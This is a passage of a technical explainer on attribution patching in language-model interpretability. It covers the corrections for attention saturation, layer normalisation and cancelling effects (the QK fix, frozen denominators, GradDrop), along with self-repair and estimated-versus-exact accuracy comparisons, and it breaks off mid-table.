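for each query position i:
    A      = softmax(score[i])                      # base weights
    change = base_query[i] · source_keys - score[i] # change in each score
    A_new  = sigmoid(log_odds(A) + change)          # each key patched alone
    lam    = (A_new - A) / (1 - A)
    b      = sum(A * G[i])
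    estimate_for_keys += lam * (G[i] - b)
```

Here the dot product includes the usual scaling. The division needs care because when a weight is extremely close to 1, a computer may round one minus the weight to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore work with the logarithms of the weights and treat the position with the largest score separately. They estimate that the correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Attribution patching already takes four, so the total is less than six per prompt pair.

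### The ranks on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B, the largest of the four language models in their experiments. In the base prompt, the model had to name the country for the city Barcelona; the source prompt used Beijing instead. The metric was the negative log probability of "Spain". They patched the queries, keys, values and head outputs at every position, ranked these nodes by exact effect, and plotted this ranking against the one from the plain estimates.

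Many nodes with large exact effects were far down the estimated ranking, especially queries and keys. Kramár and colleagues coloured each query and key by the largest change that patching it made to any attention weight. Patching many of the missed nodes changed some weight a lot, which they take as a sign of saturation. This is weak evidence by itself, because a query or key can influence the output only through the attention weights, so any with a large effect will tend to change some weight a lot, whether or not the gradient missed it.

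The better evidence is that applying the QK fix, which changes only how the estimate treats the patched head's softmax, greatly reduced the number of false negatives. Adding GradDrop, the correction for effects that cancel, brought a smaller improvement on this prompt pair. The comparison is a scatter plot for one model and one prompt pair. It concerns ranks, so it doesn't show that the corrected estimates are the right size. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless recommend the QK fix for attention nodes in general, on both single prompt pairs and sets of pairs.

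### When the exact effect is zero too

A query or key can also have a near-zero gradient for a reason the QK fix doesn't address. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If the score for the first position drops sharply, the softmax shifts its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. They call this attention self-repair.

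In the formula for keys, the slopes at the two attended positions are equal, so $G_t - b$ is zero and both estimates are zero regardless of the factor in front. These estimates are correct, because patching either key alone does not change the output. The output changes only when both scores are lowered together, which moves the attention to the third position. Patching one node at a time therefore misses the joint effect of the two keys, as it does in the "or" circuit of the first section.

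Such cases are common. Edin and colleagues searched the attention weights that mattered most to a model's output for groups of positions with weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes. Every input contained such groups, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores in a group together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

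Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass, which brings the gradient closer to the joint effect of changing several scores. This change is unsuitable for estimating the effect of one patch, because it moves the estimate away from the quantity that activation patching measures. The researchers say that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that assuming every interacting score changes together is a simplification.

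### Neurons before and after the activation function

MLP neurons saturate too. Many models use the GELU activation function, which is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs and nearly linear for strongly positive ones. If a neuron's input is −3 in the base run and 1 in the source run, its output rises from −0.004 to 0.841. If everything after the neuron is linear and the metric rises by 2 for each unit of output, the exact effect is 2 × 0.845 = 1.69.

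An estimate taken at the neuron's input uses the slope of GELU at −3, which is −0.012 because the curve dips slightly below zero before it flattens out. The input changes by 4, so the estimate is 4 × (−0.012) × 2 = −0.096, which is far too small and has the wrong sign. An estimate taken at the neuron's output uses the actual change of 0.845 and gives 1.69, the exact effect.

Taking the neuron's output as the node therefore corresponds to the QK fix. It requires no extra computation, because the two forward passes have already applied the activation function to both inputs. A query or key does require extra computation, because neither run contains the attention weights that come from combining a query from one run with keys from the other.

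Measurements by Zhang and Wang fit this reasoning. They added a second-derivative term to attribution patching to account for curvature along the patch. This reduced the error by 56–67% when the nodes were neuron inputs, but by only 2–7% when they were outputs. The small reduction for outputs suggests that little second-order curvature remains after the activation function, though higher-order terms could still cause errors.

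Choosing the output as the node avoids only the error from the patched neuron's own activation function. If an earlier node, such as an attention head, feeds a neuron that is saturated in the base run, the gradient will still understate the node's effect through that neuron. Kramár and colleagues propose a similar recomputation for estimating the effect of a single connection, as Syed and colleagues did. It first estimates how much the earlier node changes the neuron's input, then applies the activation function to the new input, subtracts the base output, and multiplies the difference by the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. If a head pushes the neuron in the example from −3 to 1, this recovers the effect of 1.69, while the plain estimate for the connection is −0.096.

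When each neuron is a separate node, this recomputation adds no multiplications to the main part of the computation. If a whole MLP layer is one node, every connection into it requires recomputing all of the layer's neurons. Kramár and colleagues calculate that this overhead is substantial for short prompts but hardly matters for long ones. They didn't test the accuracy of these corrected connection estimates.

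### What the correction leaves linear

The QK fix gives the exact change in the patched head's output, because it computes the new attention weights exactly and the patch doesn't alter the values they weight. The corrected estimate for a query is therefore the same as the estimate for patching the head's output with the output it produces given the source query. All remaining error comes from later in the model.

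Later attention layers can saturate as well. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads matter because they change the queries of the name movers. If a researcher patches a name mover's query, the QK fix recomputes that head's softmax. If they patch the output of an S-inhibition head, the estimate still uses the base slope of the name movers' attention, so it can miss the effect just as the plain method does. The QK fix doesn't change estimates for values, head outputs or neurons.

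The metric may be saturated too. Suppose only two next tokens are plausible and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.99. The slope of its log probability with respect to the logit difference is then 0.01. A patch that lowers the logit difference by 8 changes the log probability by −3.43, while the linear estimate is −0.08. On a single prompt pair, the factor of 0.01 applies to every node's estimate, so it distorts the sizes of the effects more than their ranks. In an average over many pairs, however, the pairs on which the model is most confident get too little weight.

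The logit difference avoids this problem because it is linear in the logits. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the logit difference might favour attribution patching, but they used log probability because the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. When they compared metrics for the IOI task on Pythia-12B, they found little sign that the choice of metric affected the rankings.

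On the set of 120 IOI pairs, the rankings from AtP*, which combines the QK fix with GradDrop, looked notably worse for denoising than for noising. Kramár and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain the difference. Curvature in later layers is a more likely cause. Saturation in the patched query's or key's own head can't be the reason, because the QK fix recomputes that softmax exactly in either direction. Zhang and Wang argue that curvature in later layers is the main source of error in attribution patching generally. If so, corrections at the patched node can only be partial.

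## Layer normalisation and large patches

Every patch passes through at least one layer normalisation before it reaches the logits, even a patch to the residual stream after the last layer. GPT-2 Small has 25 layer normalisations. They add little error to the estimate for a small node, such as one head's output at one position, but they can badly distort the estimate for an entire residual stream vector.

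### The gradient of layer normalisation

Let $r$ be the residual stream vector at one position after subtracting the mean of its entries, and $d$ the number of entries. The standard deviation of the entries is then $|r|/\sqrt{d}$. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the output is

$$N(r) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{r}{|r|}.$$

This always has length $\sqrt{d}$, so normalisation keeps the direction of $r$ and discards its length.

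Now add a small change $\delta$, and write $\hat r = r/|r|$ for the direction of $r$. To first order, only the part of $\delta$ along $r$ alters the length, so $|r + \delta| \approx |r| + \delta \cdot \hat r$. Dividing $r + \delta$ by this new length and keeping the first-order terms gives

$$N(r + \delta) - N(r) \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}}{|r|}\Big(\delta - (\delta \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r\Big).$$

The bracket contains the component of $\delta$ perpendicular to $r$. Normalisation only scales this component by $\sqrt{d}/|r|$, the same factor it applies to the rest of the stream. The component along $r$ has no first-order effect, because it changes the vector and its length in the same proportion.

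Layer normalisation divides by $|r|$, so the size of a patch matters only relative to the size of the stream it enters. A change of length 5 is half the size of a stream of length 10 but a fortieth the size of a stream of length 200.

### Small patches and whole streams

Nanda argues that small patches mostly avoid the problem. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. With 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04. Most of what the residual stream carries is unrelated to the circuit under study, so a patch to one head will usually be nearly at right angles to the stream. The gradient then treats normalisation as a plain rescaling, which is nearly correct. If the patch is a tenth as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream becomes 0.5% longer, and normalisation shrinks everything in it by 0.5%. The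 estimate misses only this shrinkage, which rises to 29% for a patch as long as the stream.

Patching a whole stream vector removes the old contents and adds new ones. The removal is a change along $r$, to which the gradient assigns no effect. This would be right if nothing replaced the old contents, because removing half of a vector doesn't change its direction, but it is wrong when a different vector takes their place. The estimate is the same as if the new contents were added to the old ones.

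Nanda had expected estimates for the stream near the final layer to be almost perfect, since the logits are close to a linear function of it. Consider a patch after the last layer, at the last position, where the final normalisation is the only nonlinear step left. Let the logit difference be $m_b$ in the base run and $m_s$ in the source run, ignoring fixed biases. Suppose that the two stream vectors have the same length and cosine similarity $c$. The gradient formula then gives

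$$E = m_s - m_b, \qquad \hat E = m_s - c\,m_b.$$

If $m_b = -3$ and $m_s = 3$, the exact effect is 6. When the streams are at right angles, the estimate is only 3 because it leaves out the benefit of removing the evidence for the wrong name. The estimate rises to 4.5 when the streams have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and to 5.7 when they have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found poor estimates for residual stream patches, and blamed layer normalisation for the failure near the output. Estimates for the outputs of early layers can also be poor, because few layers have added to the stream yet and each output makes up a large share of it. The first MLP layer's estimates were poor too, and Nanda suspects this is partly because the layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding. Since tokens are discrete, there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly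 between two of them.

### Holding the denominator constant

Nanda's proposed repair is to treat the denominator as a constant in the backward pass. In code, it changes one line of the normalisation:

```
centred = x - mean(x)
scale   = sqrt(mean(centred**2) + eps)     # eps avoids division by zero
output  = centred / stop_gradient(scale)   # was: centred / scale
```

The usual way to stop the gradient in PyTorch is to call `.detach()` on the denominator. TransformerLens exposes each denominator as `hook_scale`, so users can get the same result without editing the model by overwriting each one with its own saved value. The forward pass output doesn't change, and the estimates take no more computation. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in diffusion models, likewise freezes the denominator but not the subtraction of the mean.

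If the denominator is frozen, the first-order change in the output is $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/|r|$, without subtracting the component of $\delta$ along $r$. In the final normalisation example, the estimate is then exactly 6 at any angle, provided the two streams have the same length.

An exact patch recomputes the denominator, so freezing it leaves out part of the patch's effect. Nanda considers this principled if the model doesn't use normalisation to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does. GPT-2 appears to use normalisation this way to some extent. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but push all the logits about equally, which leaves the softmax almost unchanged. But replacing any of them with its average activation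 increased the model's loss. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, the same replacement had no effect. The neurons therefore seem to work by changing the denominator, and a backward pass that freezes it would give them estimates near zero.

### A model that only normalises

Kramár and colleagues worked out when freezing should help, using a toy model that only normalises its input: $M(n) = n/|n|$. They scale the clean vector, which is the base here, to length 1 and choose axes that put it at $(1, 0)$. The source vector is at $(x, y)$, with $y \ge 0$. The three outputs to compare are

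$$\text{exact: } \frac{(x, y)}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}, \qquad \text{ordinary estimate: } (1, y), \qquad \text{frozen estimate: } (x, y).$$

The exact output lies on the unit circle. The ordinary estimate lies on the line that touches the circle at the base vector, and the frozen estimate is the source vector itself. Measuring error as the distance from the exact output gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}} = \sqrt{2 + y^2 - \frac{2(x + y^2)}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{frozen}} = \left|\sqrt{x^2 + y^2} - 1\right|.$$

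The frozen error depends only on how much the length changes. For a source at $(0, 1)$, the exact output is $(0, 1)$. The ordinary estimate is $(1, 1)$, which still contains all of the old vector, and its error is 1. The frozen estimate is exactly right. For a source at $(0.9, 0.1)$, the exact output is about $(0.994, 0.110)$. The ordinary estimate of $(1, 0.1)$ misses it by 0.012, while the frozen estimate of $(0.9, 0.1)$ misses it by 0.094, nearly eight times as much. Other source vectors show how the balance shifts:

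| Source vector | Change from $(1, 0)$ | Ordinary error | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | turns by 90°, same length | 1 | 0 |
| (0.866, 0.5) | turns by 30°, same length | 0.134 | 0 |
| (1, 0.1) | small addition at right angles | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | turns by 6°, 9% shorter | 0.012 | 0.094 |
| (0.5, 0) | same direction, half the length | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1.2, 2.4) | turns by 63°, 2.7 times as long | 1.604 | 1.683 |

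Comparing the two formulas shows what decides the outcome. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two vectors and $k$ the source's length divided by the base's. Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}}^2 - \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}^2 = (1 - c)^2 - c^2 (1 - k)^2.$$

Freezing helps when this is positive, that is, when the patch turns the vector enough to outweigh any change in its length. When the lengths match, the second term vanishes and freezing can only help. Kramár and colleagues add that freezing helps whenever the cosine similarity is below one half, except in what they call weird cases with $x > 1$, such as the last row of the table. The identity also gives an exception for some source vectors that point backwards and are more than three times as long as the base. When the source is close to the base, $(1 - c)^2$ is tiny, so even a slight change in length usually makes freezing the worse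 choice.

They conclude that freezing will generally not help with heads and neurons, whose patches are small compared with the stream, but will probably help with whole residual streams, which may have similar lengths but quite different directions. They left the empirical test to later work. They also measure error as a distance between vectors, whereas a metric such as the logit difference depends on one direction in the output, so the two need not increase or decrease together.

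### Tests on real models

Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by replacing the denominators in GPT-2 Small's layer normalisations with fixed numbers. They did this one layer normalisation at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement so that it could adapt. Normalisation in the resulting model is linear, so it can't cause estimation error. They then estimated the effects of residual stream patches before every layer on 480 IOI prompts, and compared the estimates with exact patching.

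The estimates were no better. Relative to a control model with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, the improvement averaged −0.026 across layers (standard deviation 0.082), measured as absolute error summed over token positions, in units of normalised logit difference. Baroni and colleagues infer that other nonlinearities probably limit attribution patching. The result is good evidence against Nanda's explanation, at least for this model and task, although fine-tuning may have changed how the rest of the network computes. Layer normalisation might do little damage because two prompts that differ in a single name may produce nearly parallel streams. In the example of the final normalisation, the estimate lost only 5% of the effect at a cosine similarity of 0.9.

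Baroni and colleagues also measured the error that freezing causes for small components. They tested direct logit attribution, which calculates how much a head's output adds directly to a logit, using the saved denominator of the final normalisation. On 1,000 text sequences, they compared this with the exact result of subtracting the head's output from the final stream. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect. Freezing ignores how removing one head rescales everything else in the stream, and slightly rescaling a large logit can change it by about as much as a single head contributes. This fits the warning of Kramár and colleagues about small patches, but Baroni and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary gradient would have been more accurate.

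Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report much more favourable numbers in *RelP*, where they froze the denominators along with several other quantities. Their method keeps the attribution patching formula but changes the backward pass using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. They measured the correlation between estimated and exact effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, it was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with their method. Residual stream estimates also improved in most of the eight models they tested.

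It is impossible to say how much of this gain comes from the denominators, because RelP also holds the attention weights constant, which removes every effect that runs through queries and keys, and treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, since halving every estimate would leave it unchanged. Studies have nonetheless used RelP, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which examines how consistent circuits are.

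Edin and colleagues tested freezing by itself, but against a different standard. They scored the tokens of a prompt by gradient, replaced the highest-scoring tokens with whitespace, and measured how much the output changed, treating a larger change as a sign of better scores. Freezing the denominators improved the average result in 16 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.2 1B on a set of yes/no questions, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.50, but for Qwen-2.5 3B on hate speech detection it fell from 0.53 to 0.18. Freezing helped more often when combined with their two other changes to the backward pass, as removing it from the full method lowered the score in 22 of the 30 combinations.

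Edin and colleagues want to estimate a joint effect rather than the effect of one patch, as with their change to the softmax. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation amplifies what is left and partly makes up for the loss. Freezing the denominator excludes this compensation, which an exact patch of one node would include.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the rescaling effect. It removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small and measured the growth in importance of the backup heads that take over from them. With all the denominators held at their original values, the backups kept 81% of that growth, so rescaling accounts for a minor part of the compensation in this circuit.

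None of these experiments froze only the denominators in an unmodified model and compared the residual-stream estimates with exact patches. Kramár and colleagues doubt that attribution patching is a good approximation for nodes as large as a layer or a window of layers, and suggest using exact patching where possible. This is often feasible because there are few such nodes, but a sweep over GPT-2 Small's residual stream would still take 12,288 runs for a 1,024-token prompt.

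## Cancelling effects and the GradDrop correction

A node can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers add. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make attribution patching miss the node. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a second source of false negatives, besides saturation. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass with a different layer's gradient set to zero each time.

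### How cancellation magnifies an error

A node's direct effect is the change in the metric when the node takes its source value but every later layer keeps its base output. The patch then reaches the logits only along the residual stream. The indirect effect is the rest of the patch effect, and comes from later layers responding to the patch:

$$E(n) = E_{\text{direct}}(n) + E_{\text{indirect}}(n).$$

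A metric such as the logit difference depends only on the residual stream at the last position, so only nodes at that position can affect it directly. A node at an earlier position can affect the metric only if later attention layers carry its effect to the last position.

The direct effect is usually easy to estimate because the only nonlinearities it passes through are the final normalisation and the metric. The indirect effect also passes through the softmaxes and activation functions of later layers. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its true effect is 1. If attribution patching estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, its estimate of the total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. The error of 0.9 is small compared with either part but is 90% of the true total.

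In general, a relative error of $\epsilon$ in the indirect effect becomes a relative error of

$$\epsilon \, \frac{|E_{\text{indirect}}|}{|E|}$$

in the patch effect. If the indirect effect in the example had been +9, the same 10% error would have given 19.9 instead of 19, which hardly matters. The QK fix is no help here, since the error arises in later layers.

### Dropping one layer at a time

For a model with $L$ layers, GradDrop works as follows:

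1. Run the two forward passes as usual.
2. Pick a layer $\ell$ and run the backward pass with the gradient on that layer's output set to zero. The usual step $g_\ell = g_{\ell+1} + J_\ell^\top g_{\ell+1}$ becomes $g_\ell = g_{\ell+1}$, so no influence flows back through the layer.
3. Multiply each node's change in activation by its new gradient. Call the result $\hat E_\ell(n)$.
4. Do this for every layer, take absolute values, average them, and multiply by $L/(L-1)$.

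For one prompt pair, the score is

$$\hat c_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{L}{L-1} \cdot \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat E_\ell(n)\big| = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat E_\ell(n)\big|.$$

Each $\hat E_\ell(n)$ estimates what the patch would do if layer $\ell$ kept its base output. Dropping a layer before the node doesn't change the estimate, but dropping the node's own layer always makes it zero, because the node's influence can't leave that layer. The scaling compensates for that zero. Without it, in a 12-layer model, a node with a direct effect of 10 and no indirect effect would score 9.2 instead of 10.

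Now put the node from the example in a 12-layer model, and let all of its indirect effect pass through one later layer:

| Dropped layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The node's own layer | 0 |
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 10 |
| Each of the other ten layers | 0.1 |

The score is (0 + 10 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1.0, ten times the ordinary estimate. It equals the true effect only by coincidence. In a 48-layer model, the same node would score (0 + 10 + 46 × 0.1)/47, or about 0.31. If the ordinary estimate had been 1, the correct value, the 12-layer score would have been about 1.8. GradDrop can move a missed node up the ranking, but its scores are poor estimates of effect size and have no sign.

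### What the correction has to do

Kramár and colleagues justify GradDrop with the sum over paths described earlier, in which each path is a set $s$ of later layers that the node's influence passes through. If $\hat E^s(n)$ is the estimate along one path, then

$$\hat E(n) = \sum_s \hat E^s(n), \qquad \hat E_\ell(n) = \sum_{s \,:\, \ell \notin s} \hat E^s(n),$$

where the second formula holds for any layer $\ell$ other than the node's own. The direct effect is the path with no layers in it, so it survives when any later layer is dropped. They set three requirements for the new score:

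- It shouldn't be much smaller than the ordinary estimate, or GradDrop would create false negatives of its own.
- It usually shouldn't be much larger either, because inflated scores waste verification runs and can push important nodes beyond a fixed budget.
- It should be much larger when the ordinary estimate is small because of cancellation.

They support the limit on shrinkage with a bound. If only $k$ later layers matter to a node, dropping any of the other $L - k - 1$ layers doesn't change its estimate, so the GradDrop score is at least $(L-k-1)/(L-1)$ times the ordinary estimate. With three such layers out of 12, the score is at least about 73% of the ordinary estimate. The bound is useful only if most effects depend on few layers. To support this assumption, they cite work on residual networks by Veit, Wilber and Belongie.

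A GradDrop score can greatly exceed the ordinary estimate only if there is a lot of cancellation between paths. Kramár and colleagues think that a factor of more than about three is generally unlikely, though this limit is partly a judgement.

The argument that GradDrop repairs cancellation also has a gap. If the direct effect is large and the total estimate is close to zero, the indirect paths must add up to nearly the opposite of the direct effect. Dropping the layers one by one is sure to expose this cancellation when each indirect path runs through a single layer, but it can miss the cancellation when some paths run through several layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10, the paths through layer 8 alone and layer 9 alone each contribute −9.9, and the path through both contributes +9.9. The indirect total is −9.9, as before, so the total estimate is 0.1. Dropping layer 8 removes its own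 −9.9 along with the +9.9, which leaves the estimate at 0.1. Dropping layer 9 does the same, so the GradDrop score stays at 0.1, because either layer can do the cancelling without the other. Kramár and colleagues consider such failures possible but intuitively unlikely.

The case for GradDrop ultimately rests on experiments, in which it consistently reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged. The experiments didn't measure false positives, though inflated scores would make the search take more compute.

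### The neurons that GradDrop recovered

The most direct evidence of cancellation comes from Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, with MLP neurons as the nodes. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. For the most significant of these, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that later layers cancel much of the neuron's direct effect; in the example above it is 10. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

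The two high ratios fit the explanation well. If the total effect has the same sign as the direct effect, a ratio of 5.35 means that later layers cancel 81% of the direct effect, so overestimating the indirect effect by 23% would bring the estimate to zero. At a ratio of 12.2, later layers cancel 92%, and a 9% overestimate would be enough.

Cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain the neuron with a ratio of 0, because that neuron has no direct effect. A ratio of 0 isn't unusual, since most neurons sit at positions before the last, and the median ratio over all neurons is also 0. Most likely, two of the neuron's indirect effects cancel each other. If one later layer contributes +10 and another −9.9, dropping the gradient through either layer leaves the other's contribution uncancelled, and in a 12-layer model the score rises from 0.1 to 1.9.

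The path formula supports part of this explanation. If all of a node's path estimates had the same sign, dropping a layer could only bring the total closer to zero, and the score could never exceed the ordinary estimate. So any node whose score rises must have path estimates of opposite sign. But the true effects along those paths may not cancel, and only exact patches along the separate paths could show whether they do. The evidence comes from three neurons on one prompt pair, so it shows that cancellation can cause serious misses but gives little indication of how often it does.

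A later test suggests that GradDrop makes little difference to overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ranked the neurons of single layers in Gemma-2-9B, patched the top-ranked ones exactly, and kept the ordinary estimates for the rest. They then added up the remaining errors and divided by the summed size of the true effects:

| Task | Error, ordinary ranking | Error, GradDrop ranking | Seconds per layer, ordinary and GradDrop |
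|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 and 3.46 |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 and 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 and 2.62 |

This measure isn't well suited to evaluating GradDrop, which is meant to recover a few important nodes. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so recovering two or three of them may barely change the sum.

### Self-repair

Models often self-repair, meaning they cancel part of a patch's direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the patched attention head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

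They measured this for every head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of its training data and found partial repair in many heads. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes replacing a head that had been supporting the logit made the logit rise. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported that later layers compensate for the loss of a whole attention layer, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Nanda had suggested dropout as the likely reason for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, but it can't be the only cause of self-repair.

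Rushing and Nanda describe two mechanisms. The first is layer normalisation's rescaling of the residual stream, which by their rough estimate makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call the second anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The two contributions partly cancel, as +10 and −9 do. A few neurons often account for much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one particular head made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

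The IOI task involves attention heads that copy names and heads that suppress them. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how much removing all three name movers increased each later head's contribution to the logit difference. Two "negative" heads, which normally push down the name that the name movers predict, accounted for 39% of the total increase because they had less to suppress. The name movers also normally reduce the attention that backup heads pay to the name, so removing the name movers lets the backup heads attend to it and raise its logit.

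Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads also copy names on ordinary text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began copying names in IOI as well. This may be because many heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done. Rushing and Nanda regard this explanation as speculative, and note that some kinds of head don't seem to have backups.

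### Is a repaired head important?

Self-repair can make the exact effect of a patch small while the estimate stays large. Suppose patching a name mover head directly lowers the logit difference by 3 and backup heads restore 2.8 of that, so the exact effect is −0.2. If the backup heads' attention barely responds to small changes around the base run, the gradient includes almost none of this compensation, and the estimate is close to −3.

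Nanda calls this, in some ways, "a feature not a bug". The attention of backup heads is strongly nonlinear and happens to cancel the patch over the full step, so a linear approximation will probably give a large number, even if its sign is wrong. The estimate then flags a head that matters in the unpatched model but that exact patching would miss. Edin and colleagues make a similar case with an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier at a time would suggest that neither is responsible.

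Kramár and colleagues point out that when GradDrop drops the compensating layer, the estimate excludes the compensation, so the head's score is higher. GradDrop leaves the final normalisation in place, so it can't remove the part of self-repair that comes from rescaling.

The argument for counting the discrepancy as an error is that attribution patching is supposed to estimate the effect of one patch. In the example that effect is −0.2, so an estimate of −3 is wrong for a researcher who wants to know what happens when the head changes. A researcher who wants direct effects doesn't need attribution patching, since these are easy to compute for every node, as Kramár and colleagues note. Researchers also can't rely on the gradient to identify repaired components, because in the attention self-repair that Edin and colleagues describe, the gradient vanishes along with the exact effect.

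Counting the name mover's high estimate as an error seems right when judging accuracy, but Nanda's point still matters for how researchers use the estimates. If they verified the estimates with activation patching, they would discard the name mover again because its exact effect is small. To benefit from the high estimate, they have to treat a large gap between estimate and exact effect as a reason to look for backup heads, for instance by patching several heads together.

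Rushing and Nanda think it's unclear what the "true effect" of a fully repaired component would be. They are less worried about repair when searching for circuits, because it is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. A head that loses half of a very large effect will still stand out, but one near the cut-off may be missed.

### Cost, and why averaging helps

GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes but no extra forward passes. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ backward passes by reusing intermediate results. When layer $\ell$ is dropped, the gradients above it are the same as in the ordinary backward pass, so only the gradients below it need recomputing. This takes one full pass plus an average of just under half a pass per layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so it needs the equivalent of 24.5 backward passes. Together with the two forward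 passes, these take about as much compute as 51 forward passes, compared with four for plain attribution patching. Adding the QK fix is easy because the recomputed attention weights stay the same and only the gradients that multiply them change.

On a single prompt pair, this extra computation is small compared with verifying a thousand nodes. Over many pairs, it has to be repeated for each one, while the benefit shrinks. Near-cancellation depends on the sizes of the direct and indirect effects, which vary between prompts. Suppose that on a second pair the example node has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −6. With the same 10% overestimate of the indirect effect, the estimate is 3.4 and the true effect is 4. The average estimate over the two pairs is 1.75, against a true average of 2.5. Attribution patching underestimated the node's effect tenfold on the first pair, but the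 average is only 30% too low, so the node will probably rank high enough for a researcher to check it.

Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs but not for sets of pairs. For sets, they use the QK fix alone on attention nodes and plain attribution patching on neurons. They also omit GradDrop when estimating the effects of individual connections. In that setting, cancelling effects appear as separate connections with large estimates of opposite sign, so GradDrop's extra backward passes are less useful.

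## Estimated against exact effects in individual models

To check how accurate attribution patching is, researchers choose a model and a task, compute the estimated and exact effects for a set of nodes, and plot one against the other. If the estimates were perfect, every point would lie on the diagonal.

A common summary of such a plot is the Pearson correlation, $r$. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 when they show no linear trend. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values. Neither correlation depends on the scale of the estimates.

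A high correlation can also hide a false negative. Suppose that ten of 100 nodes have an effect of 1 and the rest have an effect of 0. If one of the ten gets an estimate of 0 and every other estimate is exact, the Pearson correlation is still 0.94.

### Heads and layers in GPT-2 Small

Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, starting with the largest nodes: the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. The estimates were bad for the first MLP layer's output and good for all the other layer outputs. They were also bad for the residual stream, where layer normalisation is the suspected cause, but a heat map of the residual stream estimates still gave a rough idea of where the information moved.

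Nanda then patched smaller nodes: each head's output, queries, keys, values and attention weights. Patching a head at all positions at once gives one point per head, or 144 points for each quantity. The estimates were good for all five quantities, apart from an anomaly with backup heads. Patching each head separately by position gave similar results, which is unsurprising because each head acts mainly at one pair of positions in this task. The estimates also recovered the broad outline of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found.

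Nanda explains the first MLP layer by noting that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into logits. The best vector for recording that a word has just appeared may not be the best one for predicting that word. Nanda thinks the first MLP layer avoids this problem by writing a second representation of the current token, which later layers use instead of the embedding.

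If so, patching this layer's output at the third name is much like replacing "Mary" with "John" in the prompt, and a gradient is unlikely to predict the effect of such a jump between discrete tokens. This explanation is plausible, but Nanda didn't test it separately.

The comparison covers one small model on one task, and Nanda judged the agreement from the plots without computing correlations. The comparison supports using the estimates to choose which heads to patch in GPT-2 Small, but it can't show whether they are equally good in other models.

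### The same task in eight models

Jafari and colleagues provide figures for more models from their tests of RelP on IOI. With the logit difference as the metric, attribution patching's estimates had these Pearson correlations with the exact effects:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
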